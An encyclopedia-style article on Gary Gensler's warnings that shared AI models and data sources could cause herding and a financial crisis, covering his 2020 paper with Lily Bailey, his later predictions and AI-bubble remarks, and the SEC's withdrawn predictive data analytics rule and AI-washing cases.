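# Gary Gensler's warnings that AI could trigger a financial crisis through herding

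## Gensler's career and how herding can cause a financial crisis

Gary Gensler is an American academic and former financial regulator. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, from 2021 to 2025. He taught at the MIT Sloan School of Management before that appointment and now teaches there again. He argues that artificial intelligence could cause a financial crisis because many banks, funds and brokers may rely on the same few models and data sources, and so make the same mistake at the same time. He first set out this argument at length in a 2020 paper with his research assistant Lily Bailey, and he was still making it in 2026.

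### Career

Gensler began his career at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where he ran bond and currency trading in Asia and later co-headed the finance department, according to his MIT Sloan faculty biography, *Gary Gensler*. He then joined the Treasury under President Clinton, first as assistant secretary and later as under secretary for domestic finance. While at the Treasury, he visited the offices of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) on a Sunday in September 1998. The hedge fund had lost 52 percent of its value by the end of August. He and a team from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York learned there that the fund's positions were far larger than people in the market had imagined, as the bank's president told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998).

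Under President Obama, Gensler chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and most swaps. In a 2026 interview with the economist Michael Klein, EconoFact's *On AI in Finance*, he said he had watched the data analytics of high-frequency traders and hedge funds turn into AI during those years. He also said that the economist Simon Johnson approached him in the fall of 2017 to work on cryptocurrency at MIT, and that he agreed on condition that he could study technology and finance more widely, including AI. He started in 2018 and also advised a project on the ethics and governance of AI, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gary Gensler*. He left for the SEC in 2021 and returned to MIT in 2025.

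### Teaching at MIT

His first course to reach a wide audience, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Blockchain and Money* (2018), covered Bitcoin, distributed ledgers and smart contracts. AI became more prominent in his teaching in the spring of 2020 with "FinTech: Shaping the Financial World," which he taught over Zoom in the first months of the pandemic. The calendar in MIT OpenCourseWare's *FinTech* (2020) lists two classes on AI out of twelve. Much of what he told students about AI was enthusiastic. In *The Role of AI in FinTech*, he said that machine learning and software that handles human language would bring the greatest changes of the early 2020s. He also said that a financial firm that failed to adopt machine learning would not survive.

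Gensler gave the warning in *Class 3* of the same course, on AI in finance. He named explainability, bias and privacy as the three main policy problems, and included correlated algorithms in a further list of four. But he dwelt on them, saying that he was deeply concerned that a future crisis would turn out to involve "algorithmic correlation." His example was about lending, whereas most later discussion has been about trading. A large foreign technology or finance company enters a small country, all the lenders there come to judge borrowers the way it does, and "the crisis of 2037" follows because they have all extended credit on the same pattern. He said this months before the 2020 paper and more than two years before ChatGPT.

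Gensler now teaches a course called "AI and Money." The preliminary syllabus for January 2026, Gensler's *AI and Money* (2025), covers the technology on the first day, including the supply chain of models and data centers, and its uses in trading, lending, insurance and compliance on the second. The course's aim is largely commercial, and for the main assignment students advise the chief executive of a real financial firm on a new business that AI makes possible. Gensler also teaches a course on public policy and the private sector with Johnson, who has since won a Nobel Prize in economics. In February 2026 the two launched a podcast to accompany that course, *Power and Consequences*, according to Johnson's notes to the opening episode. It covers one policy topic a week, and an episode that spring discussed what US policy on AI is and should be.

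### Herding, monoculture and systemic risk

Herding means that many market participants make the same decision at about the same time, either because they copy one another or because they follow the same signal. In the older and more familiar form, copying, investors see others selling, assume the others know something, and sell too. Gensler is mostly concerned with shared signals. Two funds with no contact will still sell together if both subscribe to a model that starts predicting losses. Herding is not always harmful, because when the signal is right, the selling moves the price to its correct level sooner.

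Monoculture makes this second route likely. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same variety. In finance it describes many firms that depend on the same model, method or data, so that one flaw affects them all. Gensler used both "herding" and "monoculture" in a July 2023 speech, the SEC's *"Isaac Newton to AI" Remarks before the National Press Club*. He said the shared signal could come from a base model, which is a large general AI model on which other firms build their own applications, or from a data aggregator, which collects data from many sources and sells it to many financial firms. He gave mortgage data as an example of aggregation. If one company holds the best pool of such data, every lender will have to go to it, a concentration he called "nearly unavoidable," as CFO Dive reported.

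Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and damages the whole system and the economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) describes the usual sequence. A problem in one firm or market spreads to others, panic undermines general confidence, lenders and investors stop supplying funds to borrowers, and jobs and productive investment disappear. Some economists at the time doubted that systemic risk existed, but the 2008 financial crisis made that doubt harder to hold.

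Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and funds around the world bought collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans, many of them mortgages, cut into slices of differing risk. Few buyers could assess the loans themselves, so they relied on ratings from three agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch. When American house prices fell, many of the ratings proved far too generous, and institutions that thought they had decided independently found that they had all made the same decision. Vereckey's *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance* reports that Gensler and Bailey cite this overreliance on ratings as a precedent. It is a precedent for monoculture in general, because the ratings did not come from AI, and heavy borrowing also caused much of the damage.

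The "quant quake" of August 2007 comes closer, because the firms involved did trade by computer model. Over four days, some of the most successful hedge funds ever to trade shares suffered record losses, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) suggests that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, probably to cover losses in an unrelated market. Its sales hurt other funds that had built similar portfolios from similar statistics, and they sold in turn. Prices rebounded sharply on the fifth day. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' actual positions, so they simulated portfolios of the kind such funds were likely to hold. They call their account "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence."

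### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 100 firms each hold $10 billion of shares. Each firm uses a model that gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and sells a tenth of its holding, or $1 billion, when it receives one. If every firm has its own model and the errors are unrelated, about five firms sell on a typical occasion, for a total of $5 billion. The chance that 20 or more sell together is about one in ten million.

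If all 100 firms use the same model, they sell together or not at all. The average sale is still $5 billion, but there is now a 5 percent chance that $100 billion of shares reaches the market at once. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which ten rival models serve ten firms each.

| Arrangement | Average sale | Chance that no firm sells | Chance that 20 or more firms sell | Chance that all 100 sell |
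|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent models | $5 billion | 0.6% | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 10 models, 10 firms each | $5 billion | 60% | 8.6% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 shared model | $5 billion | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The third column shows that with one shared model, nothing happens 95 percent of the time, so for long stretches the market looks calmer than it would without the monoculture. A few years of quiet trading would therefore be little evidence that the market was safe. The middle row suggests that competition among a handful of suppliers may not solve the problem, because ten models make a sale by every firm very unlikely but make a 20-firm sale more likely than one model does.

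If a better shared model gave false alarms only 1 percent of the time, the average sale would fall to $1 billion, but a $100 billion sale would still be roughly 100,000 times more likely than a 20-firm sale among the independent firms. However, the example assumes the extreme case. Real firms that license the same model may feed it different data, ask it different questions and overrule it, and how far they do so is an empirical question.

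### How a sale becomes a crisis

A sale of $100 billion would be less than a tenth of one percent of US capital markets, which MIT Sloan puts at $120 trillion. Whether it causes a crisis depends first on who is ready to buy. Ordinarily, when one fund sells in error, another fund with a different opinion sees a bargain. In a monoculture, the funds that would normally buy have received the same warning and are selling too. Market makers, whose business is buying from sellers and selling to buyers, can buy instead for a while, but they can also withdraw. Khandani and Lo find signs that market makers cut the money they were willing to risk from August 8, 2007, the third day of the quake, and that this made the price falls worse.

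Borrowing then spreads the damage to firms that never used the model. In another invented example, a fund owns $10 billion of the same shares, bought with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of borrowed money. Its lenders require that its assets never exceed ten times its own money. If the price falls by 2 percent, the fund loses $200 million, which leaves $800 million of its own. It may now hold only $8 billion of shares but still has $9.8 billion, so it must sell $1.8 billion, nearly a fifth of its portfolio. An investor without debt would hardly notice the same fall. The fund's sale pushes the price down further, and the next fund reaches its own limit.

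The officials who visited LTCM in 1998 feared this spiral on a larger scale. Had the fund defaulted, its more than 75 trading partners would have rushed to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions at the same time. McDonough told Congress that he worried less about their losses than about the effect on investors who had no dealings with LTCM. Those investors would have seen prices lurch, lost confidence and sold, until some credit markets stopped working for days and American businesses had to pay more to borrow. Fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put new money into the fund, which prevented the default. McDonough also said that he might have judged the danger differently had Russia's debt moratorium not shaken the markets a month earlier. The damage done by a sale can therefore depend on when it happens, and the quant quake, despite its severe losses, was largely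 over within a week.

### Rules for single firms and rules for the system

Microprudential rules keep individual firms sound, for instance by requiring a bank to hold enough capital or to test its models before relying on them. Macroprudential rules keep the financial system as a whole sound, so they must account for what firms have in common. Whichever row of the table applied, an examiner who visited any one of the 100 firms in the example would see a model with a 5 percent error rate and a possible sale that the firm could easily survive. The danger comes from the overlap between firms, which the examiner could not detect from one firm's books.

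Gensler said in the 2023 speech that regulators would need to update their guidance on model risk, but that even updated guidance would "not be sufficient" because it mainly addresses risks at individual firms. He told the *Financial Times*, as The Hill reported, that most regulation concerns individual banks, funds and brokers, whereas this problem is "horizontal." Rules that are sensible for one firm can even make the problem worse. Many funds have a policy of cutting their positions once losses reach a set level, which protects each fund individually, but in Khandani and Lo's account of 2007, these policies helped spread losses from fund to fund.

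The SEC's powers are poorly suited to this problem. It oversees brokers, investment advisers, mutual funds and stock exchanges, polices what public companies tell investors, and prosecutes securities fraud. It can therefore examine how a broker uses a model and whether the broker puts its own interest ahead of the customer's. It does not supervise banks, which answer to the Federal Reserve and other banking agencies, or insurers, which answer mainly to the states. Selling an AI model to financial firms does not by itself bring a company under SEC supervision. If that company has listed shares, the SEC can act on false statements to shareholders, but it has no authority over how the company builds the model or how many banks subscribe to it.

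The agency does have some tools that work on the whole market. Exchange rules it approved stop trading in US shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, which gives people time to notice that a model has gone wrong. The chair also sits on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of US financial regulators watch for systemic risk. In the 2023 speech, Gensler promised to act on AI only "within our current authorities," and the rule the SEC proposed that same month dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their customers.

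## Gensler's argument, from the 2020 paper to his statements in 2026

Gensler had worked out most of his argument before he joined the SEC. Gensler and Bailey (2020) set it out that November in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*. Deep learning is a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data. Gensler and Bailey expected it to make finance more efficient, widen access to it and help firms manage risk, but they also argued that broad adoption could make the financial system as a whole more fragile.

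### What deep learning changes

An older credit model might use a dozen facts about a borrower, and an analyst could see how much each one counted. A neural network works in far more dimensions. Gensler later said that such models are nonlinear and have anywhere from thousands to billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, so no single parameter has a fixed meaning that an analyst could look up. The network can find patterns that people miss, but often nobody can explain a particular prediction. Gensler and Bailey regard this opacity as inseparable from the benefit. "If deep learning predictions were explainable, they wouldn't be used in the first place," they write, as quoted in Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). Deep learning also has what they call an "insatiable demand for data," which draws firms toward whoever has collected the most.

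In his summary of the paper, Pedro Magalhães Batista of Universität Hamburg lists its three sources of systemic risk as monocultures, network interconnectedness and regulatory gaps. Interconnectedness means that firms depend on one another or on common suppliers, so one failure reaches many of them. Regulatory gaps are risks that existing rules do not cover. Gensler and Bailey then describe five pathways by which deep learning could make these problems worse: data, model design, regulation, algorithmic coordination and user interfaces.

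### The five pathways

Two lenders that train their models on the same records will tend to make the same predictions, even if different people build the models. Gensler and Bailey expect such predictions to "proceed in lockstep," and they observe that a single supplier often comes to dominate a type of data. Outside finance, they cite traffic data, where Google has Google Maps, Google Earth and Waze, as Vereckey reports. Within finance, they cite Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. It came to dominate American mortgage data by buying MERS, a registry of home loans; Ellie Mae, which makes software for processing loan applications; and Simplifile, which files property documents electronically. Such a company can also become a single point of failure, because an error or breakdown there would reach every lender that depends on it.

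Gensler and Bailey also note that newer kinds of data, such as records from smartphones, wearable devices and sensors in cars, do not go back far enough to cover a complete financial cycle. If a lender trained a model on American phone data from 2012 to 2019, for instance, the data would include no recession. Competition among data suppliers would not help much, since none has older records to sell.

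Models can also be alike because their designers are alike. Few people know how to build and manage deep learning systems, and they tend to have similar backgrounds. Gensler and Bailey mention an "apprentice effect," by which people who trained together share strong affinities. If these people favor the same techniques, their models may fail under the same conditions, even at firms that have no data in common. Gensler and Bailey also suggest that deep learning models are unusually sensitive, which could make rare and extreme events more frequent. They cite flash crashes, in which prices plunge and recover within minutes, as a possible early sign of crowding, based on the hypothesis that herding among high-frequency trading algorithms helped cause them.

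Regulation adds to the risk partly because it is uneven. Gensler and Bailey expect lightly regulated start-ups to adopt deep learning faster than large banks, which face more rules, or small community banks, which cannot afford to build it themselves. Some lending or advice may then move to the firms that regulators watch least.

A less obvious problem is that regulators can make lenders more alike when they do act. If a regulator requires lenders to explain every refusal, each decision becomes easier to explain, but only certain kinds of model will pass, and a cautious bank may well rent one from a large supplier whose product examiners already accept. This is among the paper's best points, because explainability was then, and still is, one of the first things most people ask of AI in lending.

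Trading algorithms could coordinate without any agreement or communication between firms. A model that learns from market prices is partly learning from its rivals' trades, and two such models could settle into the same strategy. Gensler and Bailey warn that regulators' existing tools might detect this only afterwards.

The last pathway is user interfaces. Many financial firms use chatbots and other virtual assistants to advise customers on investments, loans and insurance. If the software becomes standardized, customers of different firms may receive the same advice and move into or out of a whole class of assets together, even if the firms trade independently.

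The pathways are more persuasive together than separately. A firm that refuses to use deep learning may lose business to rivals that predict better. Once it adopts the technology, it needs the largest datasets and must hire from the same small pool of specialists, so its model comes to resemble everyone else's. Since nobody can interpret the models, neither the firm nor its examiners can easily see the resemblance. Each step is sensible for the firm that takes it, so better management at individual firms would not remove the danger.

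Gensler and Bailey conclude that deep learning is "likely to increase systemic risks," but they attach no probability or size to the increase. In the paper, they argue for this hypothesis from mechanism and from history. The historical cases show that herding can do great damage, but not that AI makes it more common. The same is true of the examples in Gensler's later remarks in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *'Deep learning' foreshadows risks, says Gensler*. He cited herding in subprime mortgages, dot-com shares and the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, all of which happened without deep learning.

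### The paper's remedies

Some of the proposed remedies apply to individual firms, which would map the outside data they depend on, practice "model hygiene" (care in building and testing models), and hold larger financial buffers. Regulators would also offer several ways to comply with a rule so that it does not push every firm toward the same method.

Other remedies apply to the system as a whole. Regulators would map dependencies across firms and run stress tests, which estimate how firms would fare in a severe but plausible shock. They would also conduct horizontal reviews, in which examiners study the same question at many firms at once. The remaining remedies are network-wide buffers and intervention after a failure.

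Mapping and horizontal reviews address the overlap between firms directly. Buffers leave the models as similar as before, but they work even if nobody understands the models. Axios suggests that higher capital requirements for firms that use AI might be the simplest and most effective response. It also mentions a "sniff test," in which a firm checks each AI result against an older linear model that people can interpret. This would catch some errors but also discard some of the patterns that made deep learning attractive. Gensler and Bailey call their remedies, even taken together, "insufficient to the task."

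### Base models and the warnings of 2023 to 2026

At the National Press Club in July 2023, Gensler said that advances in generative AI had made the problems in the paper more likely. His main addition was that many firms might build on the same base model. In 2020 he had mostly described firms whose separate models were similar because of common data and training. Firms that share a base model come closer to the extreme case in which 100 firms use one model.

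He also explained why there might be so few base models. Training one takes so much data and computing power that large companies have an advantage. Once a model succeeds, the applications that other firms build on it supply new data that its owner can use to improve it, and the better model in turn attracts more applications. According to the SEC's text of the speech, Gensler expected systems that handle video as well as words to strengthen this tendency, since they need even more data and computing power.

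In the speech he said that AI "may" play a central role in a future crisis. Weeks later he told *The New York Times* that it "will be the center of future crises, future financial crises," and that he expected the United States to end up with two or three foundation models. Morris and Daniel (2023), in *SEC Chair Gary Gensler predicts A.I. 'will be the center of future crises'*, compared his view with that of Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Jensen was a leading enthusiast for AI in investing, but he had called picking stocks with large language models "hopeless." If Jensen was right, fewer funds would have reason to trade on a common language model, though they could still share one for other work. The Washington Times (2023) observed that Gensler's tone grew more dire while the SEC was seeking support for its proposed rule on predictive technology.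 The timing gives some reason to read his strongest statements as advocacy, although he had made the underlying argument three years earlier.

Gensler gave his most vivid version of the warning in a speech at Yale Law School in February 2024, which the SEC published as *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with a virtual assistant and then learns that it is talking with 8,316 others. Gensler asked his audience to imagine 8,316 financial institutions that all relied on one base model or data source. He pointed out that the three leading cloud providers already had stakes in generative AI: Microsoft through OpenAI, Amazon through Anthropic, and Google through its own model. He expected thousands of financial firms to build on "but a handful of base models."

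The story from *Her* mixes two dangers. In one, the model keeps running and gives every firm the same wrong signal, which is herding. In the other, the model goes offline and every firm loses a service it needs. Gensler leaned toward the second when he retold the story in his May 2026 interview with EconoFact, saying that if OpenAI or Google went down, thousands of banks and insurers could go offline too. Firms would notice an outage immediately and could prepare for one by keeping a second supplier, but a shared error may go unnoticed for years, and a second supplier would be little help if its model was trained on the same data. Klein, the interviewer, raised this last point, and Gensler agreed.

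In the same interview, Gensler predicted that the United States and China would each probably have one or two dominant language models on which much of finance relied, though he had just named Gemini, Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic as common choices. He also estimated that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance was still machine learning of the kind firms used between 2015 and 2020. If so, shared base models account for only a small part of the present risk, and the older risks from common data and similar training matter more. Gensler said the 2020 paper "still has relevance," and if his estimate is right, it may describe finance in 2026 better than his later speeches do.

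### "Nearly unavoidable"

Gensler's most quoted warning comes from an interview in October 2023, the *Financial Times*' *Gary Gensler urges regulators to tame AI risks to financial stability* (2023). The newspaper reported his view that a crisis set off by AI was "nearly unavoidable" in the next ten years unless regulators acted quickly. It quoted only the words "nearly unavoidable" and paraphrased the rest, including the ten-year limit and the condition about regulators.

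The phrase appears again later in the article, without the condition. Gensler first says he expects a future crisis after which investigators will find that everyone relied on one data aggregator or one model, perhaps in mortgages or in part of the stock market. The newspaper then reports him adding that AI's "economics of networks" makes "it" nearly unavoidable. "It" could mean the crisis or the reliance on one aggregator or model. Network economics would explain the reliance, and in his July speech Gensler had given network effects as a reason why a few AI platforms might dominate. The second reading is a much weaker claim, because a concentrated market can go many years without a crisis. Under either reading, Gensler said directly that "we will in the future have a financial crisis," with no condition or date in that sentence.

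Among other outlets, The Hill kept the condition in its headline as "without regulation." SiliconANGLE's *SEC chair Gary Gensler warns unregulated AI could lead to financial crisis* (2023) also kept it, but attributed it to Gensler. Business Insider dropped it from the headline *It is 'nearly unavoidable' that AI will cause a financial crash* (2023). DailyAI's *SEC chair: AI will cause 'unavoidable' economic collapse* (2023) changed the financial crisis to an economic collapse and dropped the condition and "nearly," although the article itself included both. The *Financial Times* again included "without regulatory intervention" when it returned to the remark in *How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis*.

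Gensler was warning about what would happen if regulators did not intervene, so his warning was partly a request that they act. But he did not say which intervention would be enough, and three years earlier he and Bailey had judged their own list of remedies inadequate. He told the *Financial Times* that updating current measures would still not cover a base model that sits at a big technology company instead of at a broker. He had raised the matter at both the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, because he thought that no single regulator could deal with it.

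### The dates he has named

Gensler has often given years for the crisis he expects. The Washington Times includes his August 2023 remark to Bloomberg, and OODA Loop's *is deep learning the future of financial stability or volatility and crisis* (2023) includes another, about a crisis embedded in predictive data analytics.

| When | Where | Date of the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Bloomberg | "2032 or 2028 or whatever" |
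| By September 2023 | Remarks quoted by OODA Loop | 2027 or 2034 |
| October 2023 | *Financial Times* | As soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| May 2026 | EconoFact Chats | "maybe in the 2030s" |

The "or whatever" suggests that the exact years are illustrations rather than the result of a calculation. His most recent answer leaves out the late 2020s, so he may now expect the crisis a little later, though an answer hedged with "maybe" is weak evidence of that.

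Because the range is so wide, a calm 2028 or 2029 would be little evidence for or against his view. His prediction about the "after-action reports" is easier to test. If a crisis comes and the official inquiries find no common model or data source near its center, it was not the crisis he described.

### The November 2026 warning about a bubble

On November 16, 2026, CNN published an interview in which Gensler said that AI was "already a bubble" and that a downturn would begin before the presidential election of November 2028. This argument concerns the money companies are spending to build AI, and it would hold even if no bank had ever used an AI model. A crash in AI shares before 2028 would therefore not confirm the 2020 paper's warning about herding.

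The mechanism is overbuilding, in which investors pay for a new technology's infrastructure before the revenue exists, as they did with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. At some point the spending levels off and then shrinks. *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is "Already a Bubble"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Gensler as saying, "The only question is if it's a soft recession or something more dramatic." He put spending on AI infrastructure at about $800 billion a year and said that the large technology companies were spending five times as much in 2026 as three years before, according to *Экс-глава SEC Генслер* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

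Gensler expects the first failures among "neoclouds," companies that rent out computing power to AI developers. Cailian Press's *前SEC主席重磅研判* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, explains that heavy debt leaves them exposed if demand changes. The large technology companies would probably survive. He also said that lenders had lent too much too quickly, and that two practices hid their potential losses: circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, and off-balance-sheet borrowing. He compared the likely result to the recession after the dot-com crash and expected it to be milder than 2008.

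His position had hardened since the spring, and by November he was stressing the debt behind the AI boom. In the May interview with EconoFact, he treated the bubble as an open question. He cited estimates from Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan of $700 billion to $800 billion in spending for the year, or about 2.5 to 2.75 percent of US GDP. He said AI was producing perhaps a tenth or an eighth of that in revenue, which would be roughly $70 billion to $100 billion. For comparison, he said that railroad building in the 1870s had peaked at 6 or 7 percent of GDP, much of it with borrowed money, and that a depression followed. But he also gave the optimists' answer that the stock market was paying for most of the AI boom, so a crash need not be so severe.

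He also saw danger if the investments pay off, because AI would then disrupt many existing businesses, and investors might find that they had overvalued those businesses or lent them too much. He mentioned private credit funds that had lent to software companies.

Four days after the CNN interview, a post on his and Johnson's Substack (Power and Consequences, 2026, *Agents of Tech*) introduced another interview, in which he said he expected "some breakage" in "the next 18 to 30 months." Counted from the date of the post, that period runs from May 2028 to May 2029, so about half of it falls after the election he had named in the CNN interview.

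The investor Ray Dalio and the economist Kenneth Rogoff have also warned of a bubble. Scott Galloway, a professor at New York University, has pointed out that demand for AI infrastructure is increasingly concentrated in two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known dissent in the coverage came from Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research. According to Cailian Press, he thought the recent fall in AI shares could be a correction and called the market a "self-correcting bubble," in which fear of high prices keeps them from rising too far. His main evidence was that chipmakers' shares had become cheaper relative to their profits than the market as a whole, which was not the case in 1999 and 2000. This is a fair reply to the claim that investors are irrational, but a weaker one to Gensler, because the chipmakers' profits come from the same spending that he expects to shrink. If orders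 fall, those profits will fall too, and the shares will prove more expensive than they look now.

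## The rule Gensler proposed, the AI-washing cases and the opposition

Gensler's main attempt to regulate AI at the SEC was the predictive data analytics rule, which dealt with conflicts of interest between financial firms and their customers rather than herding. The commission voted 3–2 to propose it on July 26, 2023 (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*), nine days after his National Press Club speech. The rule grew out of the GameStop episode of early 2021, when amateur investors, many using phone apps, drove up the price of a struggling retailer's shares. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gensler said the proposal addressed one of four areas that staff had recommended for action after that episode.

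### What the rule would have required

The rule, which the SEC set out in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), would have applied to all broker-dealers and to all investment advisers that must register with the agency. It would have covered brokers' dealings with individuals who invest for themselves or their families. It would also have covered advisers' dealings with all their clients and with all investors in the funds they manage, so it would have reached many hedge funds.

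The SEC defined "covered technology" as any function, algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes." The definition included neural networks and large language models, whether a firm built or licensed them, and spreadsheets used to calculate what mix of assets to recommend. It did not cover a web page that only showed a customer's balance or a chatbot that reset passwords.

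The rule applied only when a firm used such technology in an "investor interaction," which meant communicating with investors or managing their accounts. It did not cover a firm's use of AI to invest its own money or to settle trades.

The rule would have required firms to test each technology for conflicts of interest before using it and periodically afterwards. A conflict existed if the technology took the firm's interest into account at all. The firm would then determine whether the conflict put its interest ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have to promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and telling customers about it would not be enough. The only exception was for conflicts that arose solely because a firm wanted people to open an account.

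Firms would also have had to write down their procedures and review them every year. They would have had to keep records of every covered technology they used with investors, the results of their tests, the reasons for each decision, and each time someone overrode or switched off the technology.

### A trading app as an example

A hypothetical trading app can send a customer one of two prompts. Its software scores each prompt by adding the customer's expected gain to the firm's expected revenue, then sends the one with the higher score. The firm can choose how much weight to give revenue.

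| Prompt | Customer's expected gain | Firm's revenue | Score without revenue | Score with revenue counted once | Score with revenue counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move savings into a cheap index fund | $40 | $1 | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| Try options trading | –$10 | $30 | –10 | 20 | 50 |

If revenue counts once, the app still recommends the index fund. The firm has a conflict of interest under the rule because its software takes revenue into account, but testing the software with and without revenue would show that this customer gets the same prompt either way. If the results were similar for other customers, the firm could record its reasoning and keep using the software. If revenue counts twice, the app promotes options trading to someone who will probably lose money, and the firm must address the conflict.

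The firm could eliminate the conflict by removing revenue from the score, or neutralize it by giving the customer's gain so much weight that revenue never decided the outcome. It could not replace revenue with the number of trades, because the SEC treated a proxy for the firm's interest as the same conflict.

The conflict can also lie in how the app presents a prompt. In the SEC's text of his Yale speech, Gensler recalled that his mother used to dress his identical twin, Rob, in red and him in green, so he might now respond less well to green prompts. He wanted to know whether an app that discovered this and showed him another color would be doing so to improve his decisions or to increase its own revenue. The older rules might not cover the choice of color, because it isn't really investment advice.

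### The objections and the SEC's replies

The two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal, and most of the industry also opposed it. SIFMA, the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, reported in *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors* that the SEC received nearly 100 written submissions, mostly from institutions and companies strongly opposed to the rule. SIFMA (2023) complained of "unreasonable and unworkable requirements".

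Many critics objected that the definition of covered technology included ordinary software. Uyeda (2023), in *Statement on the Proposals re*, called it "breathtakingly broad" and thought it might cover a desk calculator. He expected firms to spend countless hours documenting why harmless tools had no conflicts. The SEC answered that a firm with simple tools could take simple steps, such as checking whether a spreadsheet gave weight to the firm's revenue. It also argued that the definition had to be broad because a conflict in one of thousands of factors might be found only through testing. This is a good reason to include neural networks, but not spreadsheets, because anyone can read a spreadsheet's formulas.

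A related complaint concerned the work needed to comply. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce (2023) cited the SEC's estimates that a firm with simple technology would need 25 hours of initial work and one with complex technology 350, with half as much afterwards. She could not reconcile these figures with the procedures the agency described, and she predicted that small firms would give up useful technology.

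Peirce was most troubled by what the rule implied about disclosure. US securities law generally lets a firm deal with a conflict by disclosing it to the customer, on the premise that informed investors can think for themselves. The loan-market trade association LSTA (2023) likewise accused the SEC of departing from decades of accepted practice. The SEC replied that software can spread a conflict to all of a firm's customers faster than the firm can disclose it, and that existing law requires more than disclosure in some cases. The SEC's argument is more convincing for an app that adapts its prompts to each user than for a model that treats everyone alike, because no single notice could describe all the app's prompts.

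Opponents also considered the rule unnecessary. Advisers already owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and since 2019 Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to put the customer's interest first when they make a recommendation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the proposal "entirely unworkable" and said it failed to consider this existing regulation. Gensler answered, in the SEC's text of his statement, that a prompt may influence an investor without being a recommendation, in which case the investor may lack protection. The trading app Robinhood had provided some evidence for this in 2021, when it told the SEC that Regulation Best Interest did not apply to its self-directed service.

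Uyeda replied that the SEC should then have written a narrower rule to close that gap. This was probably the opponents' best point, because it holds even if Gensler was right about the apps.

### From re-proposal to withdrawal

Some of the rule's supporters also had doubts about its scope. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, who had voted for it, recalled at an SEC roundtable on AI that scope had been her chief question at the time (Crenshaw, 2025). The agency's Investor Advisory Committee voted in March 2024 to recommend changes (SIFMA, *Securities and Exchanges Commission (SEC): Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2024). At an industry conference around the same time, the head of the Investment Adviser Association told Gensler that "99.9%" of members had named the proposal as their greatest concern about the SEC (PLANADVISER, *Gensler Defends Predictive Analytics to Skeptical Audience*, 2024).

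By May 2024, Gensler had asked staff to reconsider the proposal, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Announces Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda* (2024), though Mulholland, in *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, reported that withdrawal was not under consideration. The SEC then set a non-binding target of October 2024 for a new version, according to PLANADVISER's *Swing Pricing, Predictive Analytics, Safeguarding SEC Proposals Re-Proposed*. The SEC missed that target, and Gensler left office in January 2025.

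On June 12, 2025, under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others, effective June 17. The notice, the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), gives no reason except that the agency did not intend to issue final rules. Cooley's *SEC Abandons Numerous Gensler-Era Proposed Rules* (2025) also notes the lack of detailed reasoning. Any future regulation in the area would have to start with a new proposal. Nine days before the withdrawal, Atkins had told Congress that he was returning rulemaking to "regular order," according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers* (2025). He was criticizing the agency's rulemaking in general, so neither his statement nor the notice settled whether trading apps need more regulation. At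 the roundtable that March, Peirce (2025) had asked whether firms needed any AI guidance from the SEC, and how to keep such guidance from quickly going out of date.

### AI washing

Gensler had more lasting success against AI washing, or false or exaggerated claims to investors about one's use of AI. He needed no new rule, because existing law forbids companies and advisers to mislead investors. At Yale he warned advisers and brokers against falsely claiming to use an AI model or misstating how they used one, according to the SEC's text.

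In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used AI and machine learning to analyze its clients' own data and choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had no such capability. Global Predictions, of San Francisco, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised AI-driven forecasts, and the SEC found these claims false or misleading. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

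The SEC continued to bring such cases after Gensler left. In April 2025, while Uyeda was acting chairman, it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. The agency alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did most of the work by hand. Opponents of Gensler's rule evidently did not object to applying ordinary fraud law to AI.

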